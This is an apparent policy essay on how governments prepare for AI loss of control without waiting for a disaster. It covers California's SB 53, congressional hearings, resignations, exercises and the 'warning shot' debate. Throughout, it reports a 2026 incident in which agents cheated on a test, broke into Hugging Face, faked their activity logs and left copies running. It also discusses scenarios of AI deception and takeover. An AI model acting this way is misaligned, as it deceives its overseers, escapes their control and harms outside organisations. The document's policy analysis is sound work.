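The Hugging Face break-in did not trigger the reporting duty. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, testified at a state hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Arnold and Llerena had anticipated the problem in July. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident, including loss of control, require actual harm. A developer can therefore lose control of a model without having to report it under that heading if nobody is hurt.

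The fourth kind covers deception and does not require an injury, but all of these conditions must hold:

- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring.
- It did so outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.
- The incident showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena thought the break-in arguably met the first two conditions but that the third would be the hardest to meet. Investigators later found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which strengthens the case that the first was met. This came out only after OpenAI allowed an outside investigation. A reporting law should bring such information to light, but under this one a company may not have to report anything until it already has that information.

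A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The concern is reasonable, since trivial reports could overwhelm a small office. Arnold and Llerena would require only brief notices for a wide range of unexpected or worrying events, with heavier requirements for serious ones. Their approach would cover near misses, the incidents a government most needs to hear about to prepare before a disaster.

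Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including ones on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

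California learned from the gap. In August OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). On November 18 the state published recommendations to widen incident reporting, require companies to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Officials consulted the Office of Emergency Services while writing them (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

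In Kingdon's terms, this is feedback. The report helped create the law, and the July incident showed where the law fell short. Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. He wrote that bill and was running for Congress when he said this, so he is not a neutral judge. Still, SB 1047 would at least have given the state outside audits.

The effect of reports about emergency planning is harder to see. Gruetzemacher and several research organisations have published response frameworks for loss of control, but no governor had commissioned them. Britain's planned response capability has a similar purpose, but that does not show that officials used the frameworks. Under *Government Code section 11549.65* (Public.Law), California's emergency office must already analyse, "as appropriate", threats to critical infrastructure from generative AI, including those that could cause mass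 casualties. The section refers to threats from the "use" of AI, so officials could easily read it as covering only human misuse and not a system that acts by itself.

### Hearings that create attention and hearings that record it

A hearing can make legislators aware of a problem or put on record a concern they already have. Earlier events can help show which of these a hearing did, as can anything people learned or promised there.

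Congress held hearings on AI risks before the summer's incidents. At a December 2025 hearing, members of both parties agreed that AI was about to make cyberattacks much worse but did not know what to do about it, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* (2025). At another hearing, which Newsday covered, members raised concerns including federal workers' use of chatbots, fake pornography, military uses and AI's demand for energy. Without an event to focus on, legislators could easily agree that AI was worrying even though their specific concerns differed.

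The main example at the Senate hearing on September 30, 2026 was the Hugging Face break-in. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) lists the hearing under the subcommittee on disaster management, which Josh Hawley chairs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, and LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, describe the five witnesses' testimony.

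| Witness | Main contribution | What it would help with |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Painter, METR, which evaluates AI models | An account of how OpenAI's agents cheated and tried to hide it | Understanding the incident |
| Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI | Independent evaluators inside companies, better monitoring and readable records of models' reasoning | Prevention |
| Paul Ohm, Georgetown University | Strict liability for serious harm, meaning that victims would not have to prove negligence | Compensation and deterrence |
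| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project, a forecasting group | Compulsory disclosure of incident logs and of computing power spent on safety research | Information for government |
| Kurt Gaudette, Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity firm | Better information-sharing and a clear federal contact during attacks | Emergency response |

Only Gaudette's proposal was mainly about responding to an emergency. He cited a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, where an AI system guided an intruder to the network that runs the industrial controls and quickly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. He warned that many smaller American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks. His proposals would be useful whether a person or an escaped agent was behind an attack.

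The hearing mostly reflected attention that already existed. House Democrats had sent OpenAI and Anthropic letters with a combined 51 signatures, according to The Next Web's *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that two House members introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on September 3, which would direct a federal standards agency to write guidance on using AI agents securely. Hawley had announced the day before the hearing that he planned a liability bill. He and the Democrat Chris Murphy proposed civil and criminal penalties for developers whose agents were responsible for hacking.

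The senators at the hearing also disagreed. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee stressed competition with China. That argument reduces the pressure to act by making delay look prudent. Democrat Ruben Gallego doubted that China, which controls its internet so tightly, would let AI agents operate unchecked. The previous day, AI executives had signed safety commitments that President Trump called "morally binding". Companies could point to those commitments as an alternative to legislation.

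Hearings can still help with the policy stream, because testimony is one way advocates get policymakers used to an idea. A proposal from September might reappear in a bill next year. But none of the five witnesses worked for a government agency. This was an important gap for preparedness, because nobody had to tell the disaster management subcommittee what the federal government would do about the next escaped agent.

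The August hearing in Sacramento did more in this respect. An emergency official had to state whether his office's rules covered the incident, and his answer revealed a specific flaw that legislators could fix. The state's November recommendations included wider reporting, but they can't be attributed to the hearing alone, because OpenAI and others had also called for changes.

### Expert statements and resignations

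In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety. It called for making the reduction of extinction risk from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Such a statement informs everyone at once and takes almost no effort to issue. It does not prove that the harm is possible or give any official a particular task.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced. In a test of messages on 1,063 people, existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children did best. Internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the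 2023 statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

Search data are a rough measure, because someone who has just read about the statement has little need to search for it. Low interest also doesn't mean low support. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60 per cent of people were concerned about loss of control, although people ranked AI well below problems such as war and unemployment. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely American voters on June 10 and 11, before the July incident, and 84 per cent agreed that Congress should ensure the risk of losing control of AI is addressed. People tend to agree with pollsters' statements, so the true figure may be lower. Still, a government that wanted to prepare would probably have faced little public opposition.

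Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to build demand for AI regulation through concerns such as children's safety and jobs. This might make AI more important to voters, but it could easily leave out loss of control. A parent worried about chatbots has good reason to want age limits and warnings, neither of which would help contain an escaped agent. Trippenbach and colleagues also measured what moves the public, while many preparedness decisions depend on a few officials. The 2023 warnings may have had more effect on those officials, as Cheung's study of British policy suggests.

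Resigning is a stronger signal than signing a statement because the person gives something up. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning in a post that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged. The post reached officials and the public at the same time, much as a disaster would, and in it he blamed two companies by name.

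The timing makes it hard to tell how much influence Coxon's resignation had. OpenAI had announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in weeks earlier, and Mission Local reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for slower development. The same company's lead safeguards researcher had left in February. The break-in may have made Coxon's warning more believable, and may itself have seemed more important because of it.

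Hawley's position suggests that legislators could act without accepting the warning. LaCasse reports that Hawley was unsure whether AI would lead to human extinction but was deeply concerned about agents carrying out cyberattacks. Politicians can feel urgency after a resignation without knowing what to do. For emergency planning, a former employee's account of how a company detects and stops a runaway agent would probably be more useful than an estimate of the chance of extinction.

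### Exercises and written scenarios

An exercise makes officials act as though an event had happened. It cannot prove that the event is possible, because the scenario is invented, but it is a good way to find out who thinks they are in charge. Exercises helped officials prepare for bioterrorism in this way before 2001.

The US government has rehearsed some AI emergencies. In June 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the first federal tabletop exercise on AI security incidents, in which officials and companies talked through an imagined case. It held a second that September. In January 2025 it published the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which draws on both exercises and explains how companies and agencies can voluntarily share information about such incidents.

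The playbook is a real change, and it came without a disaster. But both exercises treated AI mainly as a cybersecurity matter. The playbook also relies on companies to volunteer information, and Hugging Face learned who had attacked it only when OpenAI checked its own systems.

An exercise on loss of control would have to test different decisions. Officials would need to know who can order a cloud provider to switch off its servers, what happens to hospitals that depend on them, and how anyone would confirm that every copy of an agent had stopped. Confirming this can be difficult. OpenAI took days to find a final copy of one of the models behind the July break-in. An exercise would be most useful if participants also had to agree who would fix each problem they found, and by when.

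Written scenarios and fiction are cheaper and reach more people, but they are less reliable. *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo and others, describes month by month how AI companies might automate their own research and lose control of the result. Vice President JD Vance told The New York Times in May 2025 that he had read it, but the administration's later actions give little sign that the scenario changed its plans. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that such scenarios feel unrealistic because most people have no intuition for exponential growth.

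In 2023, President Joe Biden watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI, and an aide told the Associated Press that it gave him more to worry about. Biden signed a major executive order on AI that October, but his staff were already working on the subject, so the film probably reinforced a concern he already had. As with Clinton and *The Cobra Event*, a story may matter most when it reaches a leader whose staff have a policy ready. A leader's personal interest is also a weak basis for a programme that must outlast the leader, and President Trump later rescinded Biden's order.

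### What each substitute can do

The substitutes for a disaster differ most in whether they assign responsibility. Evaluations and public warnings can alarm officials without giving anyone a task, while a reporting law or an exercise has to involve particular people.

| Substitute | Functions it can serve | Evidence | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Proof that a capability exists; urgency when results change fast | UK funding before July 2026 and US action on new models in June, though the causes are uncertain | Measures what a model can do, not whether people can control it |
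| Expert reports | Some proof; responsibility if a government adopts the advice | California report and SB 53 | Politicians narrow the proposals, or nobody in government is waiting for them |
| Reporting laws | Responsibility; early information for officials | SB 53's portal and the August finding that the break-in fell outside it | The threshold requires harm, so near misses go unreported |
| Hearings | Shared information; responsibility if an official must answer | Sacramento in August, more than Washington in September | Members record their concern and leave without assigning a task |
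| Expert statements | Shared information | Little public response to extinction warnings, possible effect on British officials | Concern without a specific remedy |
| Resignations | Shared information; urgency; blame for a company | Surge in attention after Coxon left Anthropic | The argument moves to extinction and away from response plans |
| Exercises | Responsibility; a temporary sense of urgency | CISA's exercises and 2025 playbook | The scenario covers a familiar threat, or nobody repairs the faults it reveals |
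| Written scenarios and fiction | An imagined form of proof | Vance read *AI 2027*; Biden watched a film about a rogue AI | Effect depends on one reader and fades when that person leaves |

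## The dispute over waiting for a warning shot

People who work on AI safety have argued for years about whether governments will prepare for loss of control only after an AI system has hurt someone. They usually talk about warning shots rather than focusing events, and some of their disagreement comes from the difference between the two terms.

### Where the term comes from

*What is a "warning shot"?*, an AI safety reference page, credits the term to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) imagined a world that hands more and more work to AI systems, some of which seek influence for themselves. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company runs off with the money or a law enforcement system seizes resources to avoid being shut down. People broadly understand what is happening but cannot tell how large the danger is, and reducing it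 would be expensive. Christiano thought society might therefore not respond "until we have a clear warning shot". He added that if people were good at fixing small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one.

In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, proposed a demanding standard for warning shots in *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?* An event would count only if it changed the minds of more than half of the officials, researchers and other relevant people who had dismissed the risk of extinction from AI. His example was an AI system about as clever as a very smart politician that tries to take over the world and gets no further than North Korea. Somebody replied that COVID-19 would probably not count as a warning shot for worse pandemics by this standard. People now use the term much more loosely. OpenAI applied it to the Hugging Face break-in,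 and a day later it appeared in the headline of Kahn and Forlini's Fortune article, *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026).

The essayist Gwern thinks the idea is circular. If a warning shot is whatever convinces people of a risk, someone who promises to take the risk seriously after a warning shot is only promising to be convinced when something convinces them. AI safety writers could avoid this circularity as Birkland does, by calling an event "potential" until its effects are known. The Hugging Face break-in is still only a potential warning shot by Kokotajlo's standard, because nobody has shown that half the sceptics changed their minds.

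A warning shot signals a future danger, while a focusing event gets a problem onto the agenda. Either can happen without the other. If a model copied itself to another server during a laboratory test, specialists might be alarmed but ministers might never hear of it. A series of deaths linked to chatbots could occupy a legislature for a year without giving it any evidence about whether anyone can stop an escaped agent.

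### Waiting until people are hurt

Computer scientist Stuart Russell says the head of one AI company, whom he did not name, told him privately that the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster, because governments would then regulate AI. NDTV reported the remark in *Chernobyl-scale disaster warning in AI pioneer Stuart Russell's note to world*.

Wilkinson and colleagues give the most careful version of this argument. In their view, governments do not lack foresight but are deadlocked because the United States and China both put national advantage first, companies know far more than regulators, and no international body can compel any of them. The European Union set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, while industry estimates put capital spending by the largest cloud companies at $527 billion for 2026. A crisis can break such a deadlock because it makes inaction harder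 to sustain, leaves less time for objections, and lets a few officials make decisions that many others could normally block. After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, governments agreed to binding nuclear safety conventions that Cold War tensions had previously prevented.

This argument is strong for international limits on AI development, which need rivals' consent. It is much weaker for emergency planning, because Britain does not need China's permission to name a lead agency, and governments have prepared for several other threats before a disaster at home. Even for treaties, harm alone is not enough to produce agreement. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that after Chernobyl, governments could negotiate through the existing International Atomic Energy Agency, whereas COVID-19 killed millions of people and produced few lasting international arrangements.

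*Warning shots*, an essay on risk, describes how its writer ignored advice about an unhealthy habit until a routine blood test showed high triglycerides, a type of fat, then changed almost immediately. The writer concludes that people tend not to act without a warning shot. But the test was an indicator that hurt no one, and it worked because the number was personal and easy to understand. This suggests that people may need something concrete more than they need harm.

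### Relying on leaders to protect themselves

The AI researcher David Krueger argues in *Warning Shots: A Theory*, a post from August 2026, that leaders do not need a disaster to take AI seriously. He thinks people compare AI with the wrong problems. With those problems, politicians could usually risk waiting for a disaster because their own lives were not at stake. A single AI incident, however, could kill everyone, including them, perhaps with no smaller disaster beforehand. Once leaders understand this, Krueger expects them to treat AI as seriously as a possible war with a rival power. His main comparison is with nuclear weapons, whose destructive potential governments recognised before one had exploded.

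Nuclear history supports only part of this. Leaders took the bomb seriously in advance, and they responded by building it. After the Second World War, the American and Soviet governments both said they wanted disarmament, but could not agree on terms and built tens of thousands of warheads. Fear did lead the United States to prepare for an attack. It created a federal civil defence agency in 1950, the year after the first Soviet nuclear test, although no enemy had used a nuclear weapon on American soil. By then, however, officials had seen what happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

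Krueger's theory also depends on leaders believing that the danger is real. President Trump calls it a hoax, and researchers' warnings in September did not change his position. Krueger regards inattention and false beliefs as fixable problems. One reader replied that this relies too much on logic, because most people's beliefs about such things are emotional and change when something visceral happens. The reader thought that a detailed scenario, a short film or even a video game might work in place of a real disaster.

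The Engagious focus groups give the reply some support, because a simple account of the break-in seemed to persuade people more than executives' warnings did. But a president with advisers is in a different position from a focus group, and a vivid scenario is probably more useful to an official who already has a draft plan to go with it.

### Persuading people before anything happens

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development reject the hope that a disaster will win support for their cause. They argue that an event helps only those who have already taught people what it would mean. In one of their scenarios, an AI system controlling intensive care machines kills several thousand patients because it has calculated that this would minimise costs and suffering. The news arrives from one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty update, and a bereaved family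 suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has accepted another explanation or lost interest.

The same campaigners see the release of ChatGPT in 2022 as a warning shot that worked, at least for some people. It hurt nobody, but it shocked those who had firm ideas about what computers could not do. Someone who had thought hard about language and machine learning could see a computer hold a conversation and conclude at once that AI as capable as humans might arrive within their lifetime, because they had already done most of the reasoning.

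*Will there be warning shots?*, from the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar argument. If governments responded to a disaster by stopping the race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), that would probably be because people had already begun to worry about it. Kingdon's view that events hold attention by reinforcing existing concerns also supports this.

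The focus groups complicate these campaigners' argument, because explaining the break-in weeks later still seemed to affect people who had not heard of it. So some persuasion can wait until after an event, if somebody is ready to do it. The argument is also hard to disprove, because whenever an event changes nothing, campaigners can say there was too little persuasion beforehand. A fair test would compare countries that had similar incidents after different amounts of campaigning, but nobody has done this for AI.

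Campaigners and emergency planners also need to persuade different people. Kingdon thought advocates had to soften up both specialists and the wider public. A pause would impose large costs on powerful companies, so its supporters probably need to win over voters, while emergency planners may need to persuade only a few dozen officials.

### Whether anyone would survive the first disaster

People who wait for a warning shot assume that the first serious loss of control will leave people able to respond. Kokotajlo doubted this in 2020 because he thought there was only a narrow range of ability in which an AI system could do frightening damage but could still fail if it tried to take over. He thought a system in that range would probably realise it could fail and wait. He put the chance of one gambling on a hopeless attempt at about 5 per cent.

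*If Anyone Builds It* goes further, arguing that a hostile superintelligence would give no warning shots. Any disaster that people survived would almost certainly involve a much weaker system, so people could easily draw the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist tricked an AI model into helping to make a biological weapon, the model's developer might argue that a more intelligent model would have noticed the trick.

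One reply disagreed with Kokotajlo. Its writer expected AI systems to embezzle money, threaten their users and desert from armies long before any could take over a country. Kokotajlo's argument works best if all dangerous systems want to seize power and hide their intentions until they can, and the writer thought there was only a 10 to 20 per cent chance of that. Another reply suggested that a dangerous system might defeat itself, for instance by destroying the data centre it was running on.

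The incidents of 2026 support these replies, because people still caught agents that had got past barriers and broken into other organisations' systems. But the agents at Hugging Face were seeking the answers to a test, so their failure to stay hidden is weak evidence about a system that is trying to escape for good.

Even a wide range of ability might not last long. Suppose that agents become able to do serious damage at one level, and become impossible to contain once they can complete tasks k times as long. If the AI Security Institute's trend for cyber tasks continued, with task length doubling every five months, the time between the two levels would be:

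months available = 5 × log₂(k)

If k were 16, governments would have 20 months. Nobody knows the value of k, and better security could raise it. Still, a government that began planning only after the first serious incident could use up most of those months writing a law and hiring staff. Doubt about whether people will survive the first disaster is therefore a reason to write the response plan early, because the plan is useful only if they do.

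### Whether small failures are repaired and forgotten

In early July, OpenAI staff repaired the agents' message channel without realising how much it mattered, and then resumed the tests. This was close to what Christiano had worried about when he wrote about fixing small failures. Gwern had expected early warnings to look like easily patched bugs, so that people with a reason to carry on would conclude from the lack of harm that there was no danger.

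According to *If Anyone Builds It*, AI companies also learn less from their failures than engineers in older fields. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 crew members in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. They understood every component, so they could redesign the spacecraft, and six of the seven later Moon landing missions succeeded. When an AI model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside the model.

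The contrast is a little too sharp, because investigators of the Hugging Face break-in did identify specific faults in the test. Those findings help with designing a safer test, but they do not explain why the agents were willing to attack an outside company. Without knowing why, nobody can be confident that the next model will behave differently.

The public remembered the break-in, and several governments were still working on responses in December. Problems were forgotten earlier, inside the company, when there was no outside victim to complain. Nobody should leave small failures unrepaired so that bigger ones can alarm the public. Companies could instead report the failures they repair, which would remove the danger while still warning the public.

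### Races and badly aimed laws

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) sets out eight conditions for an event to produce an effective response. The event has to be likely to happen, come early enough, feel visceral, occur suddenly and surprise people. People also have to attribute it to AI and turn against further AI development, and someone must have a workable policy available. Even if each condition is likely to be met, the chance of meeting all eight may be low. For example, if each had an 80 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance of meeting all eight would be 0.8⁸, or about 17 per cent. The true figure could be higher because the conditions are not really independent, since a sudden event is also more likely to surprise people.

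The same post compares two cyberattacks. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which made little lasting impression outside the security profession. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the south-eastern United States, never reached the pipeline's control systems. But the company stopped pumping, drivers queued for petrol and the White House became involved. Disruption that people notice in their daily lives seems to matter more than technical sophistication.

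The condition about turning against AI development is unnecessary for emergency planning. The post describes a warning shot as failing if the response goes into making society more resilient rather than restricting AI. That makes sense for people who want to halt the development of superintelligence, but someone who wants hospitals to have a plan for an escaped agent would consider the same response a success.

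A shock can also speed up a technology rather than restrain it. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. It harmed nobody, but Americans concluded that they were falling behind. Within a year Congress had passed the National Defense Education Act to pay for training in science and languages, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had roughly tripled. The space race followed. It did not rule out agreement, but it was 1967, ten years after Sputnik, before the United States and the Soviet Union joined a treaty that banned nuclear weapons in orbit.

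Governments might not react to a loss of control as they did to Sputnik, because Sputnik was a rival's success rather than a failure. The risk of a race is greatest if an incident shows how powerful AI agents are as well as how hard they are to control. Something like this happened on a small scale after the Hugging Face break-in. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that the chipmaker Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to promote open AI tools for security. The Trump administration had made developers limit the cyber abilities of the best American models, so Hugging Face could not use them to defend itself and had turned to Chinese models instead. Platformer regards the alliance mainly as a lobbying effort, but its members could cite a real problem, and they proposed to solve it by making more AI available.

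Legislators may also fail to act, or target the wrong thing. If Anyone Builds It gives an example of each. After COVID-19, governments did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though scientists could not rule out a laboratory accident as the source of the pandemic. After September 11, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. The website suggests that prepared politicians might similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence.

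Keeping a policy ready for a crisis can also help bad policies succeed. Officials who wanted a war in Iraq were well prepared, which helped them attach a bad solution to an unrelated event, the September 11 attacks. Advocates who use an incident to promote a proposal should at least be able to explain how the proposal would have prevented the incident or reduced the damage.

### The objection to hoping for harm

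Some people in AI safety openly hope for a warning shot. Others find this callous, because the victims would be the people AI safety is meant to protect, and nobody would have asked for their consent. Wilkinson and colleagues explicitly deny that crises are desirable, but they recommend preparing to use one.

The best defence of hoping for a warning shot is that a small disaster is better than extinction. A thousand deaths would be preferable if they were certain to prevent eight billion. But evidence from other hazards gives little reason for such certainty, and the thousand people might die while the larger risk remained.

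Hoping for a warning shot is hardest to defend when the person hoping has other choices. The executive in Russell's story could publish the company's incidents, support a reporting law or slow down. People who seem to want a disaster are also less believable when they warn of one. Flood planners don't have this problem because nobody suspects them of wanting a flood.

Policy windows also open when no harm has occurred. Budgets, elections, new ministers and revisions of a national risk register all give advocates opportunities whose dates they know in advance.

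### What emergency planners can prepare

Advocates who want to be ready for a policy window recommend writing documents, building coalitions and practising explanations in advance, much as policy entrepreneurs do in Kingdon's account. This approach has worked before. Wilkinson and colleagues describe how American officials drafted an amendment to the Montreal Protocol on hydrofluorocarbons, the gases that had replaced CFCs, years before governments could agree on it. When the politics changed in 2016, governments adopted an amendment comparatively quickly. Wilkinson and colleagues want similar drafts for AI, divided into parts so that governments can use those that suit the crisis.

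Some advocates think the first 72 hours largely settle how people interpret an event, so they want a spokesperson, a briefing and a policy request ready by then. Speed probably helps, but the deadline is too strict. Critics of OpenAI built much of their case for negligence on details the company published weeks after its first announcement. Planners who announce a cause on the first day may also have to withdraw it days later.

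For emergency planners, the useful distinction is between what they can settle now and what they will learn only from the event.

| Item | Settle in advance | Leave until the event |
|---|---|---|
| Risk register entry | A plausible bad case and the services it would disrupt | A revised estimate of likelihood |
| Lead agency | Who takes charge, and who replaces them at night | Which other agencies need to join |
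| Trigger | The facts that activate the plan | Whether those facts are present |
| Emergency powers | Who may demand data or restrict a system, for how long and with what review | Which systems to restrict |
| Technical team | Staff, security clearances and contacts at AI and cloud companies | The diagnosis |
| Public explanation | What loss of control means and who will investigate | The cause and the culprit |
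| Funding request | The cost of staff, equipment and a yearly exercise | Gaps that the event exposes |

Several of these items come from Wilkinson and colleagues, who propose giving AI safety institutes a formal role in crises rather than just an advisory one. They also recommend expert teams that can work across borders, and private channels between governments like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. They would place emergency powers under court oversight and strict transparency rules so that officials could not use a crisis to escape normal scrutiny.

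The trigger needs the most thought. If it requires deaths or large losses, it will, like California's reporting law, miss the incidents from which a government could learn most. One alternative would activate the plan whenever an agent is operating on someone else's systems without permission and its developer cannot confirm within 24 hours that every copy has stopped. The Hugging Face incident would have met that condition, since OpenAI needed days to find the last copy. Planners could test this trigger against the other incidents of 2026 to see how many false alarms it would have caused.
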